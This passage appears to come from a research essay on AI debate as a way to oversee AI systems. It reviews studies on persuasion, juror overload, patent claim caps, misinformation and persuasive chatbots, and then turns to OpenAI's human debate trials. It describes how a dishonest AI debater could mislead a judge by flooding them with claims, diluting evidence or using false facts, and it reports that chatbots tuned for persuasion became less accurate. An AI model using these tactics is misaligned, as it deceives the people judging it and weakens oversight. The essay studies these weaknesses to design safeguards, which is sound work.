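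Averaging cannot fully explain the smoking experiment, however. Participants rated the two strongest reasons at 6.61 for seriousness and the other eight at 5.79, so the average of all ten was 5.95. Yet people who saw the full list rated the consequences of smoking at only 4.80, well below even the average for the weaker reasons. With 34 people, this may be chance, or a trivial reason such as better-smelling clothes may have made the whole list seem less serious.

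Whether people add or average also depends on whether they are comparing options. Weaver and Garcia, in *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, found in four studies that people average when they judge one package by itself and add when they judge two side by side. One example is a résumé that lists a job at Goldman Sachs, with or without another job at a railway credit union. Krüger and colleagues (2014), in *The Presenter's Paradox Revisited*, similarly found in three experiments that people favoured a product with an add-on more strongly when they could compare it directly with the same product without the add-on. Krüger and colleagues suggest that a direct comparison draws attention to whatever one option has and the other lacks.

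A judge in an AI debate sees two cases. If that makes judges add up the strengths of arguments instead of averaging them, a debater can gain by including minor reasons that would have weakened the same case had the judge read it alone. This is consistent with the simulated trial of 1974, in which people heard both sides and extra arguments helped whichever side made them. Weaver and colleagues also suggest that people might add if the arguments appear on separate pages or after a delay instead of in one list, and arguments in a debate usually arrive over several turns.

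The comparison is imperfect because two résumés that both include Goldman Sachs differ only in the extra job, whereas opposing debaters may have no argument in common. The judge might still average the arguments within each case to form separate impressions, and then compare the two. An experiment could test this by adding six mild but accurate reasons to one side of a debate and having some judges read that side alone and others read both. Until someone runs it, it would be unwise to rely on the presenter's paradox to discourage debaters from making too many claims.

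### Irrelevant information

The dilution effect, which Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley described in 1981, is easy to confuse with the presenter's paradox, but it concerns irrelevant information. Weaver and colleagues illustrate it with a student who studies 30 hours a week. People expect such a student to do well, but they may expect less if they also learn the student's favourite colour, because this irrelevant fact weakens the influence of the study hours on their prediction.

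One reason may be that people assume what others tell them is relevant. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* describes an experiment in which people judged a product from positive or negative information about it. Uninformative details made both kinds of information less influential, which the article attributes partly to this assumption. Peters and Rothbart give another explanation in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*. They argue that an irrelevant detail weakens predictions about a person by making them seem a less typical example of a category, such as "hard-working student". A detail that fits the category should therefore strengthen those predictions, even if it is equally uninformative.

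A debater who pads a good case with irrelevant claims might therefore weaken it. But dilution could also help the side that is wrong. Suppose Alice has one decisive piece of evidence, a test report showing that a dam's spillway leaks. Bob cannot refute the report, but he can tell the judge when the dam opened, who designed it and how many people visit it each year. If these details dilute the report's influence, Bob benefits without saying anything false or giving any reason to think the dam is safe. The original experiments had no opposing sides, so we don't know whether this works in a debate. Alice could point out that the details are irrelevant, but that would use some of her time.

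If the conversational explanation is right, an easy remedy might be to tell judges in advance that debaters may include irrelevant material. Unlike a general warning about people with an agenda, this would give judges no reason to prefer a case just because it is short.

### Overloaded jurors

The persuasion experiments used short messages, and nine arguments about an exam are not hard to follow. Trials can be much more demanding. Horowitz, ForsterLee and Brolly (1996) showed jury-eligible adults a videotape of a complex civil trial. They varied how complicated the witnesses' language was and how much information the trial contained, including the number of plaintiffs.

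The plaintiffs' injuries differed in severity, so the researchers could check whether jurors awarded more money to those who were worse off. Jurors did this only when the information load was low and the language was simpler. Complicated language impaired their ability to compensate the plaintiffs appropriately, but not their memory of the evidence. A memory test alone would therefore not show whether a debate judge is coping, because someone can remember two claims and still be unable to tell which matters more.

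Jurors blamed the defendant less when there were more plaintiffs, despite evidence pointing the other way. The comparison with arguments is imperfect, since several people's injuries may be harder to keep track of than several reasons for one conclusion. Still, the result suggests that overload does not always favour whoever causes it. The more worrying effect for AI debate is that jurors became less able to tell strong claims from weak ones. If judges in a debate did the same, the side with the weaker claims would gain the most.

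In a later experiment, Horowitz, Bordens and colleagues gave 120 mock jurors a civil trial, varying the amount of information, the clarity of the evidence and how technical the experts' language was (*The Effects of Complexity on Jurors' Verdicts and Construction of Evidence*, 2001). When the evidence clearly favoured the plaintiffs, technical testimony made jurors more likely to side with them. Technical language can apparently help a sound case win, even though complicated language in the earlier experiment made jurors worse at deciding what each plaintiff deserved. Picking the right side is a separate task from weighing the details, and a judge in AI debate may be asked to do either.

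### Notes and early instructions

Courts can reduce the burden on jurors by limiting what the parties present. They can also help jurors handle that burden, for example by letting them take notes and explaining the law before the evidence instead of after it.

ForsterLee, Horowitz and Bourgeois tested note-taking and early instructions in simulated civil trials in the early 1990s, using plaintiffs with injuries of different severity. Jurors who took notes distinguished better between the plaintiffs and remembered more of the relevant evidence than those who didn't. Early instructions also helped jurors distinguish between the plaintiffs. These results are encouraging because the researchers measured the quality of the jurors' decisions and not just their confidence in them.

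Results from real courtrooms were weaker. In field experiments in American trials, Heuer and Penrod found little evidence that notes improved jurors' recall, but also little sign of the harms that critics had feared. Real trials differ from one another and rarely have a known right verdict, so a modest improvement would be hard to detect. In *Jury Decision Making*, Devine, Clayton and colleagues (2001) reviewed 206 studies of real and mock juries and listed trial structure among the factors that consistently affected decisions. However, those juries deliberated as a group, while an AI debate may have only one judge.

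Early instructions seem easier to adapt to AI debate than note-taking. A judge who knows before reading what would settle the question can check each new claim against it, and may find it easier to set aside true but irrelevant claims. Notes may matter less for memory in a written debate, where the judge can reread the transcript, but they could still help the judge track which claims the other side has answered.

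## Courts that limit how many claims a party may bring

American judges often limit how many claims a patent owner may bring to trial, which is the closest thing in law to a working claim budget. Appeal courts usually let lawyers decide how many issues to raise, but judges have long warned that raising many weakens an appeal.

### What a patent claim is

A patent claim is a numbered sentence in a patent that defines what the patent covers, not an assertion that something is true. Robins Kaplan's *IP* (2012), a law firm article, describes each claim as a separate invention that the owner can stop others from using.

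But each claim an owner takes to court brings its own disputes. The Northern District of California's *Standing Order for Patent Cases Before District Judge Trina L. Thompson* (2026) includes a tongue-in-cheek sample about a patent on a method for counting ducks. One side says a duck is a bird that quacks, and the other says it is a bird that swims. The judge has to settle this before a jury can decide whether the defendant's method infringes the claim. The defendant may also argue that the claim is invalid because somebody else counted ducks this way first. A second claim with different wording can raise all of these disputes again.

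A patent owner usually needs only one valid, infringed claim to win. Suppose a jury has a 10% chance of wrongly siding with the owner on any one claim, and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one such error is 41% with five claims and 81% with 16. Errors on similar claims are probably correlated, so the real increase would be smaller. But extra claims can still help an owner who deserves to lose, even if the jury judges each one just as carefully.

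### In re Katz

The leading decision on these limits is *In re Katz Interactive Call Processing Patent Litigation* (2011), from the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases. Katz, a licensing company, owned patents on automated telephone systems and filed 25 lawsuits against 165 companies in 50 corporate groups. It asserted 1,975 claims from 31 patents.

Both sides accepted that the case needed a limit. The trial judge let Katz pick up to 40 claims against each corporate group, which it then had to narrow to 16 after discovery, when the parties exchange evidence. The judge also capped the total across all the lawsuits at 64. But Katz could add more claims if they raised questions of infringement or validity that its existing claims did not.

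To use this exception, Katz had to show that a defence against one of its existing claims did not apply to the new claim in much the same way. Suppose a company's defence is that its telephone system never stores callers' answers. Another claim that requires stored answers would fail for the same reason, so it would not qualify. A claim that covers systems without stored answers needs a different defence, so it could qualify.

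Katz did not try to show this for any particular claim. Instead, it asked the judge to set all the unselected claims aside for later, and it appealed when the judge refused. It argued that the procedure violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair treatment before a person loses property, because a judgment on the selected claims might prevent it from ever suing on the others. It also argued that the defendants should have to prove that the unselected claims were duplicates.

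The Federal Circuit rejected this argument. The defendants had given examples of duplicates and shown that Katz's thousands of claims came from only eight underlying descriptions of inventions. Katz was in the best position to say which claims were different, so it was fair to make Katz do so. The limit was also fairly loose, since the trial judge let Katz select almost 100 claims in total instead of 64.

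The Federal Circuit did not approve every possible limit. It could have reversed the trial judge if Katz had shown that a particular claim raised a separate issue and the judge had still excluded it. The court also left open exactly how the judgment would affect later lawsuits over the unselected claims.

For AI debate, the exception is the most useful part of *Katz* because it gives a fairly clear test of whether a claim is new. A claim is new if the opponent would need a new answer to it. This test would let an honest debater exceed the cap with several independent reasons, but not with several versions of the same reason. However, it would not screen out false claims that differ from one another. Most of a Gish galloper's claims would pass easily, because an answer about radiometric dating, for example, does not deal with polonium halos. An AI debate would therefore need a further condition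 for lifting the cap, such as evidence that the extra claim could change the verdict.

### The 2013 model order

In July 2013 the Federal Circuit Advisory Council unanimously approved *A Model Order Limiting Excess Patent Claims and Prior Art* (2013), a template that trial judges could adapt. It limits both the number of patent claims and the amount of "prior art" the defendant may cite, meaning earlier inventions and publications that might make a claim invalid. Otherwise, the defendant can cite any amount. The cuts come in two stages, before and after the judge decides what the disputed words in the claims mean.

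| Stage | Patent owner's claims | Defendant's prior-art references |
|---|---|---|
| Before the judge's ruling on the wording | 10 per patent, 32 in total | 12 per patent, 40 in total |
| After the ruling | 5 per patent, 16 in total | 6 per patent, 20 in total |

If the case involves only one patent, the limits per patent rise by half. Either side can ask for higher limits, but must show good cause and explain why the particular additions are necessary.

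According to Crowell & Moring's *Federal Circuit Advisory Council Provides Unofficial Guidance to Further Streamline Patent Litigation* (2013), the model order came down from the council's website after two days, and the site carried a notice that neither the court nor the council endorsed it.

Trial courts adopted it anyway. The Eastern District of Texas introduced a revised version in October 2013 through General Order 13-20. The Northern District of Texas' *Third Amended Procedure for Management of Dallas Division Patent Cases*, in effect since June 2026, still includes a model order of this kind. An earlier version of its *Model Order Focusing Patent Claims and Prior Art* used the 2013 numbers.

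Other courts leave the matter to individual judges. The Northern District of California's *Patent Local Rules* (2026) require patent owners to list every claim they assert but set no maximum. *Claim Limits and Claim Narrowing* (Summersgill, Major and colleagues, 2024) reported that most courts still had no fixed limit and that judges' orders varied widely. One judge cut 629 claims to 15, and another cut 82 to 40.

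Summersgill and colleagues, lawyers who have obtained such limits for defendants, argue that the limits don't harm patent owners. In 34 trials in 2022, owners presented an average of about five claims. In a dispute between the tractor makers Deere and AGCO, the judge cut Deere's 200 claims to 39, then 20, then 10, and only two reached the jury. But the average doesn't show how many claims owners would have presented if judges had let them, because some owners in the 34 trials presented few claims only after a judge had made them choose or had rejected the rest.

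### Who chooses, and when

Under all these orders, the patent owner chooses which of its claims to keep. This makes the cap less harmful to an owner with a good case, who can keep the claims most likely to win. An AI debater with the wrong answer would likewise keep its most convincing false claims, so a claim budget would reduce the number of claims without necessarily raising the share that are true.

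The timing is a compromise between the two sides. If a patent owner has to choose its claims early, it may not yet know how the defendant's product works or what defences it will face. The Federal Circuit mentioned this risk in *Katz*. The Texas committee that revised the model order moved the first deadline later, partly because the parties often disagree about whether a defendant has handed over enough documents. The later date also lets each side see how the other interprets the claims before choosing.

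If the patent owner chooses its claims late, the defendant has to prepare for claims that will never reach the jury. Summersgill and colleagues note that lawyers usually get only seven hours to question a witness before trial. Divided equally, that gives them 13 minutes per claim for 32 claims, or 42 minutes per claim for ten. Meanwhile, the owner can concentrate on the claims it plans to keep. A *Docket Control Order* (2024) for a trial in Marshall, Texas, set the deadline for the owner's final choice of claims ten days before jury selection and gave the defendant three more days to name its final arguments against their validity.

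Policy debaters gain a similar advantage by making many arguments and then abandoning the ones their opponents answered well. However, a patent owner has to drop claims before trial, so the defendant can spend all its time before the jury on the rest. An AI debate could copy this by letting both sides exchange long lists of claims privately, then cut them down before the judge sees anything. The judge would have less to read, but the debaters would still need enough time to examine the full lists.

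A cap also needs a rule for what counts as one item. The Texas committee noticed that a defendant could combine a few prior-art references into a huge number of arguments that two or more earlier inventions together made the patented one obvious. Twenty references can form 190 pairs. The committee therefore counted each combination as a separate reference in the final round. A claim budget in AI debate would have the same problem if a debater could join five assertions with "and" and call them one claim.

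Judge Thompson's order in California sets a simpler rule for disputed terms, such as "duck". The court will interpret up to ten, and the parties may group terms that raise the same issue. If they submit more than ten without permission, the court interprets only the first ten and may penalize the parties. This rule would be easy to automate in an AI debate because nobody has to decide which claims matter most, but the judge would not consider an important claim that a debater listed eleventh.

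### Should an appeal raise every complaint?

On appeal, a lawyer can usually list as many of the trial court's mistakes as will fit in the brief, the written argument to the judges. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Jones v. Barnes* (1983), David Barnes, who had been convicted of robbery, suggested several grounds for appeal to his court-appointed lawyer. The lawyer rejected most of them, considered seven possible grounds and argued only three in the brief. A federal appeals court held that the lawyer should have argued every reasonable ground Barnes requested.

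The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the Constitution does not require appointed lawyers to raise every claim their clients want raised. It warned that a brief which raises everything can bury good arguments "in a verbal mound made up of strong and weak contentions." Justice Blackmun accepted the result but thought that, as a matter of ethics, lawyers should give their advice and then let the client choose. As his objection suggests, the person who cuts a claim may not be the one who suffers if it was right.

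The majority relied on a 1951 article by Justice Robert Jackson, who wrote that "Legal contentions, like the currency, depreciate through over-issue." Jackson thought judges are open to the idea that a lower court made a mistake, but less so as the number of alleged mistakes grows, because a long list suggests that the lawyer has little confidence in any of them. A 1980 manual for lawyers similarly warned against raising more than three or four issues.

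These judges describe something like the averaging in the presenter's paradox, where minor reasons weaken a good case. Their advice also reports their own reactions, and the data give it little support. Morrison and Darby studied briefs from the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court. According to Morrison's summary, quoted in the blog post *Does appellate folk wisdom hold up?* (2018), neither the number of issues nor the length of the brief had a statistically significant relationship with success. Citing more sources was associated with better results, up to a limit of between 43 and 50 sources. These results do not rule out a modest penalty for raising many issues.

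Samaha, Heise and Sisk (2020), in *Inputs and Outputs on Appeal*, studied civil appeals in three federal courts. They found no evidence that short briefs are more persuasive, and some evidence that long briefs help the side bringing the appeal. But a long brief may develop a single issue in detail, so the finding does not show that raising more issues helps.

Appeals that raise many issues could fail more often even if judges ignored the number, because a lawyer with one excellent ground may argue only that one, while a lawyer with no good grounds may try eight. A link between many issues and failure would therefore not prove the judges' advice right. Judges who noticed this pattern could reasonably treat a long list as a sign of weakness, but doing so would be unfair to someone whose trial really contained eight serious mistakes. It would also be risky in AI debate, where debaters could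 learn to make a false case look strong by keeping it short.

### Page limits, timed trials and repeated evidence

Courts also use page limits, which make lawyers choose among issues because each extra issue leaves less room for the others. This roughly limits the number of claims, but only if judges give little credit to an issue with almost no support. In policy debate, an unanswered one-line argument can count as true, so a time limit has the opposite effect and rewards short arguments.

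In a timed trial, the judge gives each side a fixed number of hours and usually counts cross-examination against the side asking the questions. A party that calls a dozen unnecessary witnesses therefore uses its own time, but the opponent must also use time to challenge them. As with the six-minute speeches described earlier, equal time does not help much if a claim takes longer to refute than to make.

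Under Federal Rule of Evidence 403, a judge considers the content of evidence instead of its quantity, and may exclude relevant evidence if its value is substantially outweighed by dangers such as misleading the jury, wasting time or "needlessly presenting cumulative evidence." A judge might hear two engineers testify that a dam's spillway leaks and refuse to hear ten more make the same point. This protects jurors from mistaking repetition for independent support. But in a jury trial, the judge can review the evidence before the jurors hear it. An AI debate with a single judge would need another person or system to do this, one that understands the subject well enough to recognize repetition.

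### Do these limits make verdicts more accurate?

Courts adopted limits on patent claims mainly to save money and keep cases manageable. The Texas committee changed the model order's title to emphasize reducing costs. The Advisory Council said a narrower focus would also improve the quality of decisions, but it offered no data.

Comparing past cases with and without caps would not settle whether caps help judges decide correctly. Judges tend to impose caps in the largest cases, which are probably also the hardest to get right, and there is rarely an independent way to know who should have won. In *Katz*, the trial judge ruled against every selected claim involved in the appeal. Even with fewer claims to consider, the judge applied a rule about computer patents too broadly, and the Federal Circuit set aside part of the ruling for that reason.

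In the mock trials, overloaded jurors became worse at telling severe injuries from milder ones, which is better evidence that a cap could help. But the researchers decided what to leave out of those trials. Under a court's cap, each side decides for itself and has a strong incentive to keep what will persuade the jury, whether or not it is true.

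## False claims in large numbers: misinformation research and persuasive chatbots

Courts rarely have an independent way to know which side's claims were true. Misinformation researchers can check each claim, so their work shows more directly whether people believe falsehoods because there are so many of them.

### The firehose of falsehood

In *The Russian "Firehose of Falsehood" Propaganda Model*, Paul and Matthews (2016) of the American research organisation RAND described how Russian propaganda had changed since 2008. Russian sources spread large volumes of it quickly and repeatedly through many channels, with little regard for truth or consistency. One former internet "troll" reported a daily quota of 135 comments of at least 200 characters each. Russian sources also gave many explanations for the downing of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, few of them plausible. When one story failed, they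 moved on to another, much as policy debaters abandon arguments their opponents answered well.

To explain why this might work, Paul and Matthews drew on published psychology experiments. These are the main claims they took from them:

| Psychological claim | What the propagandist adds |
|---|---|
| People with little interest in a subject may respond more to the number of arguments than to their quality | Arguments |
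| Several sources persuade better than one, especially if they give different arguments for the same conclusion | Sources |
| A statement seems truer when people have met it before | Repetitions |
| People tend to accept the first account they hear and favour it afterwards | Speed |
| Witnesses who give more details, even trivial ones, seem more credible | Details |
| People forget where they heard a claim, so their distrust of the source fades | Time |

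Only the first row is about claim volume alone, and it is the same finding about careless readers as in the persuasion experiments of the 1980s. The other effects could make even a single claim more believable, so a claim budget would do little to reduce them.

Paul and Matthews applied laboratory results to a Russian propaganda campaign that seemed to be having some success, but they did not measure its effect on anyone's beliefs. A propagandist can also produce many messages that hardly anyone sees. Re: Russia's *Mistrust Makers* describes a study of social media users in the last month of an American election campaign. On average they received four posts a day from Russian sources, compared with 106 from American media and 35 from politicians, so the Russian posts made up less than 3% of the total. A judge in an AI debate is much more exposed, because each debater supplies about half of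 what the judge reads.

### How much repetition helps

Psychologists call the third claim in the table the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to process, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth.

Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, tested how the effect changes with more repetitions. Participants spent about an hour reading trivia online, such as the length of a giraffe's pregnancy, and rated how interesting each statement was. Some statements appeared once and others many times. A week later, participants rated the truth of these statements and new ones on a scale from 1 to 6.

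| Times seen a week earlier | Experiment 1 (51 people) | Experiment 2 (57 people) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

In Hassan and Barber's second experiment, seeing a statement once raised its truth rating by 0.62. Eight more showings added 0.52, and the next 18 added only 0.09, which was not statistically significant. All the statements were true, partly because the researchers did not want to leave anyone with false beliefs. Earlier research had found that repetition raises belief in unfamiliar true and false statements about equally, so it would help whichever side of a debate used it.

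These small experiments are better evidence about the shape of the curve than about the usual size of the effect. To estimate the size, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, they estimated that repetition raises truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations, which is fairly small. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, used data from 567 people and found the effect immediately, after a day, after a week and still after a month.

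There are two reasons to expect repetition to increase belief less in AI debate. First, Ye and colleagues point to studies in which the effect shrank when people had to judge a statement's accuracy at first sight, as debate judges do from the start. Second, repetition can make people suspicious. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment with a newspaper interview that stated up to seven times that microcredits had reduced poverty. Repetition made readers more inclined to believe the statement, but it also made them trust the speaker less and suspect an attempt to persuade them, which lowered their belief again.

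Repetition also adds no new claims, and software could probably find and delete it. Since the gain from repeating a claim levels off quickly, a debater with time left would probably do better to make a new one.

### Answering many claims

Paul and Matthews thought refutation seldom works once people have absorbed a falsehood, and preferred to warn audiences in advance or reach them first with the truth. They advised anyone who must refute a claim to repeat the refutation and give an alternative account to replace the false one. If refutation were generally this weak, it would be a serious problem for AI debate, which depends on one debater exposing the other's mistakes.

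Experiments with a live opponent are more encouraging. *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions* (Schmid and Betsch, 2019) reports six experiments in which people followed a discussion with someone who rejected a scientific finding, for example on vaccination. The denier did the most damage to the audience's attitudes when nobody responded. Correcting the content of the claim reduced the damage, and so did exposing the technique behind it. Schmid and Betsch found no evidence that combining the two worked better than using one.

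*A call for immediate action to increase COVID-19 vaccination uptake* gives an example of each kind of rebuttal. If someone says that vaccines should be 100% safe, a content rebuttal would describe how safe vaccines are. A technique rebuttal would point out that the demand is impossible to meet, because no medical product is completely safe. *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism* lists four other common techniques: citing fake experts, arguing illogically, picking only convenient data and alleging a conspiracy.

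Exposing a technique could save a lot of time against an opponent who makes many claims. In the earlier example, Bob could refute only four of Alice's twelve claims in six minutes. If the twelve relied on four bad techniques, each used for three claims, and exposing a technique took as long as refuting a claim, Bob could answer all twelve in the same time. However, a claim can be true even if the argument for it is bad, so exposing the technique removes a reason to believe the claim without showing that it is false. A dishonest debater could also accuse an honest one of picking convenient data, and the judge might not know enough to tell whether the accusation was fair.

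Adding people who speak up for science seems to help less than rebutting a denier's arguments. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* reports an experiment that added advocates for science to a discussion with a denier. The extra advocates did not significantly reduce the denier's influence overall, but there was tentative evidence that they helped when one of them delivered a rebuttal.

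An honest debater might also worry about giving too many rebuttals, since some researchers had warned that a long list of counterarguments could make people defensive and strengthen the false belief. Ecker and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Refutations of equivocal claims*. Across three experiments, four to six counterarguments reduced belief at least as much as two did. Irrelevant counterarguments did not reduce belief, so people were not just responding to the number of counterarguments.

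Weak arguments may still be a risk. *The paradox of argument strength* reports an experiment on support for a railway project. The 57 people who read one strong argument gave an average rating of 3.75, the 58 who read the same argument with three weak ones gave 3.47, and the 57 who read only the weak arguments gave 2.70. People seem to have averaged the arguments, although the strong one clearly counted for more than a quarter of the result. But the previous experiment, on another topic, suggested that weak arguments added to the effect of a strong one. A debater is probably safest giving every sound rebuttal there is time for and leaving out the weak ones.

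### Chatbots that argue with facts

Until recently, nobody had counted factual claims across thousands of persuasive conversations, because people would have had to do it by hand. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) used AI to count them. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 AI models that argued for one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

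The researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of eight instructions. Some told the model to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values or listen first and argue later. One told it to provide facts and evidence, and another simply told it to be as persuasive as possible. The instruction to use facts worked best, moving opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

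To find out why, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, extract every checkable factual claim from the chatbots' messages, which yielded 466,769 claims. A version of GPT-4o that could search the web then rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and the researchers treated anything above 50 as accurate. The 2025 preprint reports a test of this system in which two professional fact-checkers examined 198 messages by hand. Their claim counts correlated with the system's at 0.87, and their accuracy ratings at 0.84. That is good agreement, but all 198 messages came from a single model, so the system may have been less reliable on messages from the others.

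Instructions that produced more claims were generally more persuasive. Each extra claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.30 points. Across instructions, the correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.77, but with only eight instructions, the plausible range was 0.09 to 0.99.

Hackenburg and colleagues then predicted how many claims each combination of model, training, instruction and personalization in the experiments would produce. This number alone accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between combinations, and for 75% among models that companies such as OpenAI had already refined for public use. By comparison, giving the chatbot information about the person it was talking to increased persuasion by less than half a point on average.

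The experiments did not vary the number of claims on its own. A chatbot told to use facts may also choose better arguments, explain them more fully and sound more knowledgeable. The 44% is therefore best read as an upper limit on how much the number of claims alone contributed, and the true share could be much lower.

### More persuasive and less accurate

The software rated 81% of claims as accurate, but that share tended to fall as the chatbots became more persuasive. When told to use facts, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. The accuracy of GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, also fell when it was told to use facts, from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

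The researchers also trained a model to predict which of at least a dozen possible replies would change a person's mind most, and sent only that one. For openly available models, this added 2.32 points of persuasion and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points, even though nobody had told the models to lie. This is a small-scale version of the earlier worry about training debaters on human verdicts.

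Hackenburg and colleagues also identified the combinations that should persuade most, and compared them with the average.

| | Average combination | Most persuasive combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion (points) | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims rated inaccurate | 16.0% | 30.0% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives roughly one inaccurate claim in an average conversation and seven in the most persuasive kind. The number of accurate claims also rose, from about five to about sixteen. Someone who checked a few claims at random would therefore usually find them true.

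The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the experiments, inaccurate claims had no additional persuasive effect once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. More likely, a chatbot trying to produce 25 facts in a few minutes runs out of true ones. This is only mildly reassuring for AI debate, because if false claims work as well as true ones, a debater defending a wrong answer can use them to make up for a shortage of true ones.

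### Chatbots against champion debaters

Some of the same researchers also compared chatbots with skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did.

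The researchers suspected that the AI won because it wrote so much more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. So the next experiment included a constrained AI, whose messages had to be about as short and slow as the debaters'. In the same experiment, 43 of the debaters had two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place.

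The unconstrained AI beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points, but the constrained AI tied with them. The limits cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants also rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less. Their ratings of how understood they felt fell about half as much as those two ratings.

This is probably the best experimental evidence that limiting what an AI can write reduces its persuasive power. But the limits changed the length and speed of the messages and the number of claims all at once, so the experiment does not show what a claim budget alone would do. With the limits, the AI's average word count per conversation fell by more than 80%, from roughly 1,900 to 350, but its claims fell by only about two thirds. It therefore used around 30 words per claim, down from around 50.

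Other results also suggest that the number of claims matters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, it accounted for 89% of the differences in average persuasiveness, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. The number of claims also predicted persuasiveness better than the number of words did.

The coached debaters fit this pattern less well. Coaching raised their claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of four to five. Their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be chance, yet they tied with a constrained AI that made more than twice as many claims. Good debaters can apparently make up for making fewer claims, perhaps by choosing better ones or responding more closely to the other person.

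Participants were very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up. The AI's advantage was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue. Judges in AI debate would therefore need the opponent to point out what is false.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why making more claims is more persuasive, but their data cannot distinguish between them. Each claim might add a little support, a longer list might be more likely to include an argument that a particular person finds convincing, or people might treat the length of the list as a sign of a strong case. In the first two cases people may be responding sensibly to what they read, at least when the claims are true, while in the third they are responding only to the number of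 claims.

### From opinions to verdicts

These chatbots had no opponent, so the setting is closer to what researchers on AI debate call consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. Participants could object, but they usually had neither the facts nor the time to check a dozen claims. In a debate, the other side could use its turn to say which of the 37 claims are false, and Schmid and Betsch's results suggest that even one rebuttal can help. However, the opponent would still have to choose which claims to answer, and the chatbot experiments did not measure how people treat claims left unanswered.

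The participants were also giving opinions on policy questions, which have no correct answer. Someone who supports a tax more after hearing 30 claims about it has not necessarily made a mistake, even if some of the claims were false. Conspiracy theories are a better test because the truth is often known. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which an AI with no opponent persuaded people to reject conspiracy beliefs, and others in which it persuaded people to adopt them.

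A shift in opinion is also different from a verdict. A persuader who moves someone from 20 to 35 on a 100-point scale has had a large effect but would still lose. One figure from the 2026 experiments is closer to a verdict. Of the people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

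By a rough calculation, ten extra claims that nobody answered might move a judge by two or three points. In 2025, each claim was associated with a shift of 0.30 points. In 2026, the unconstrained AI made about 25 more claims than the constrained one and gained 4.2 points, or 0.17 per claim. A shift of two or three points would change the verdict only if the judge was already close to undecided. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in Science (2025), similarly calls AI persuasion effective but not extraordinary.

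Even an effect of two or three points could be a problem for AI debate. Debate is most needed on questions where judges start out undecided. If extra claims reliably gave a small advantage on those questions, and opponents could not cancel it by answering the claims or adding their own, training would reinforce the tactic.

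## OpenAI's debates between people, 2019 to 2020: claim budgets, narrowing and cross-examination

A few years before the work on persuasive chatbots, researchers at OpenAI ran debates with people standing in for the AI systems. Each debater had an opponent and the questions had correct answers, whereas the chatbots had no opponent and most of their questions had no correct answer. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the first part of this work, from the second half of 2019. The researchers made rules that capped the number of claims, narrowed the debate to one of them and stopped debaters from changing what a claim meant. They then found a kind of bad argument that could get past all of these rules.

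### Physics puzzles with known answers

In each debate, two people who understood a puzzle argued in front of a judge who did not. One defended the correct answer and was honest throughout, while the other defended a clearly worse answer by any means the rules allowed. Most of the puzzles came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. In one, an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts.

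The researchers wanted puzzles that smart, attentive judges often got wrong and that no single argument could settle. The debaters also had to understand why the answer was right. A question about slinky springs was a problem because videos showed clearly what the spring did, but nobody on the team could find a convincing explanation.

At first, the debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, and crowd workers judged the transcripts. The team planned to compare the judges' accuracy after reading a debate with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading one explanation, which might be right or wrong. The team dropped this plan, partly because the workers rushed. But debates still failed too often when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them and could question the debaters.

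Barnes and colleagues therefore set a much higher target. They wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. They reasoned that any real advantage for honesty should be large enough to see without a careful statistical comparison. From then on they mostly debated among themselves. When the wrong side did well, they looked for the reason and changed the rules.

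### What went wrong in free-text debates

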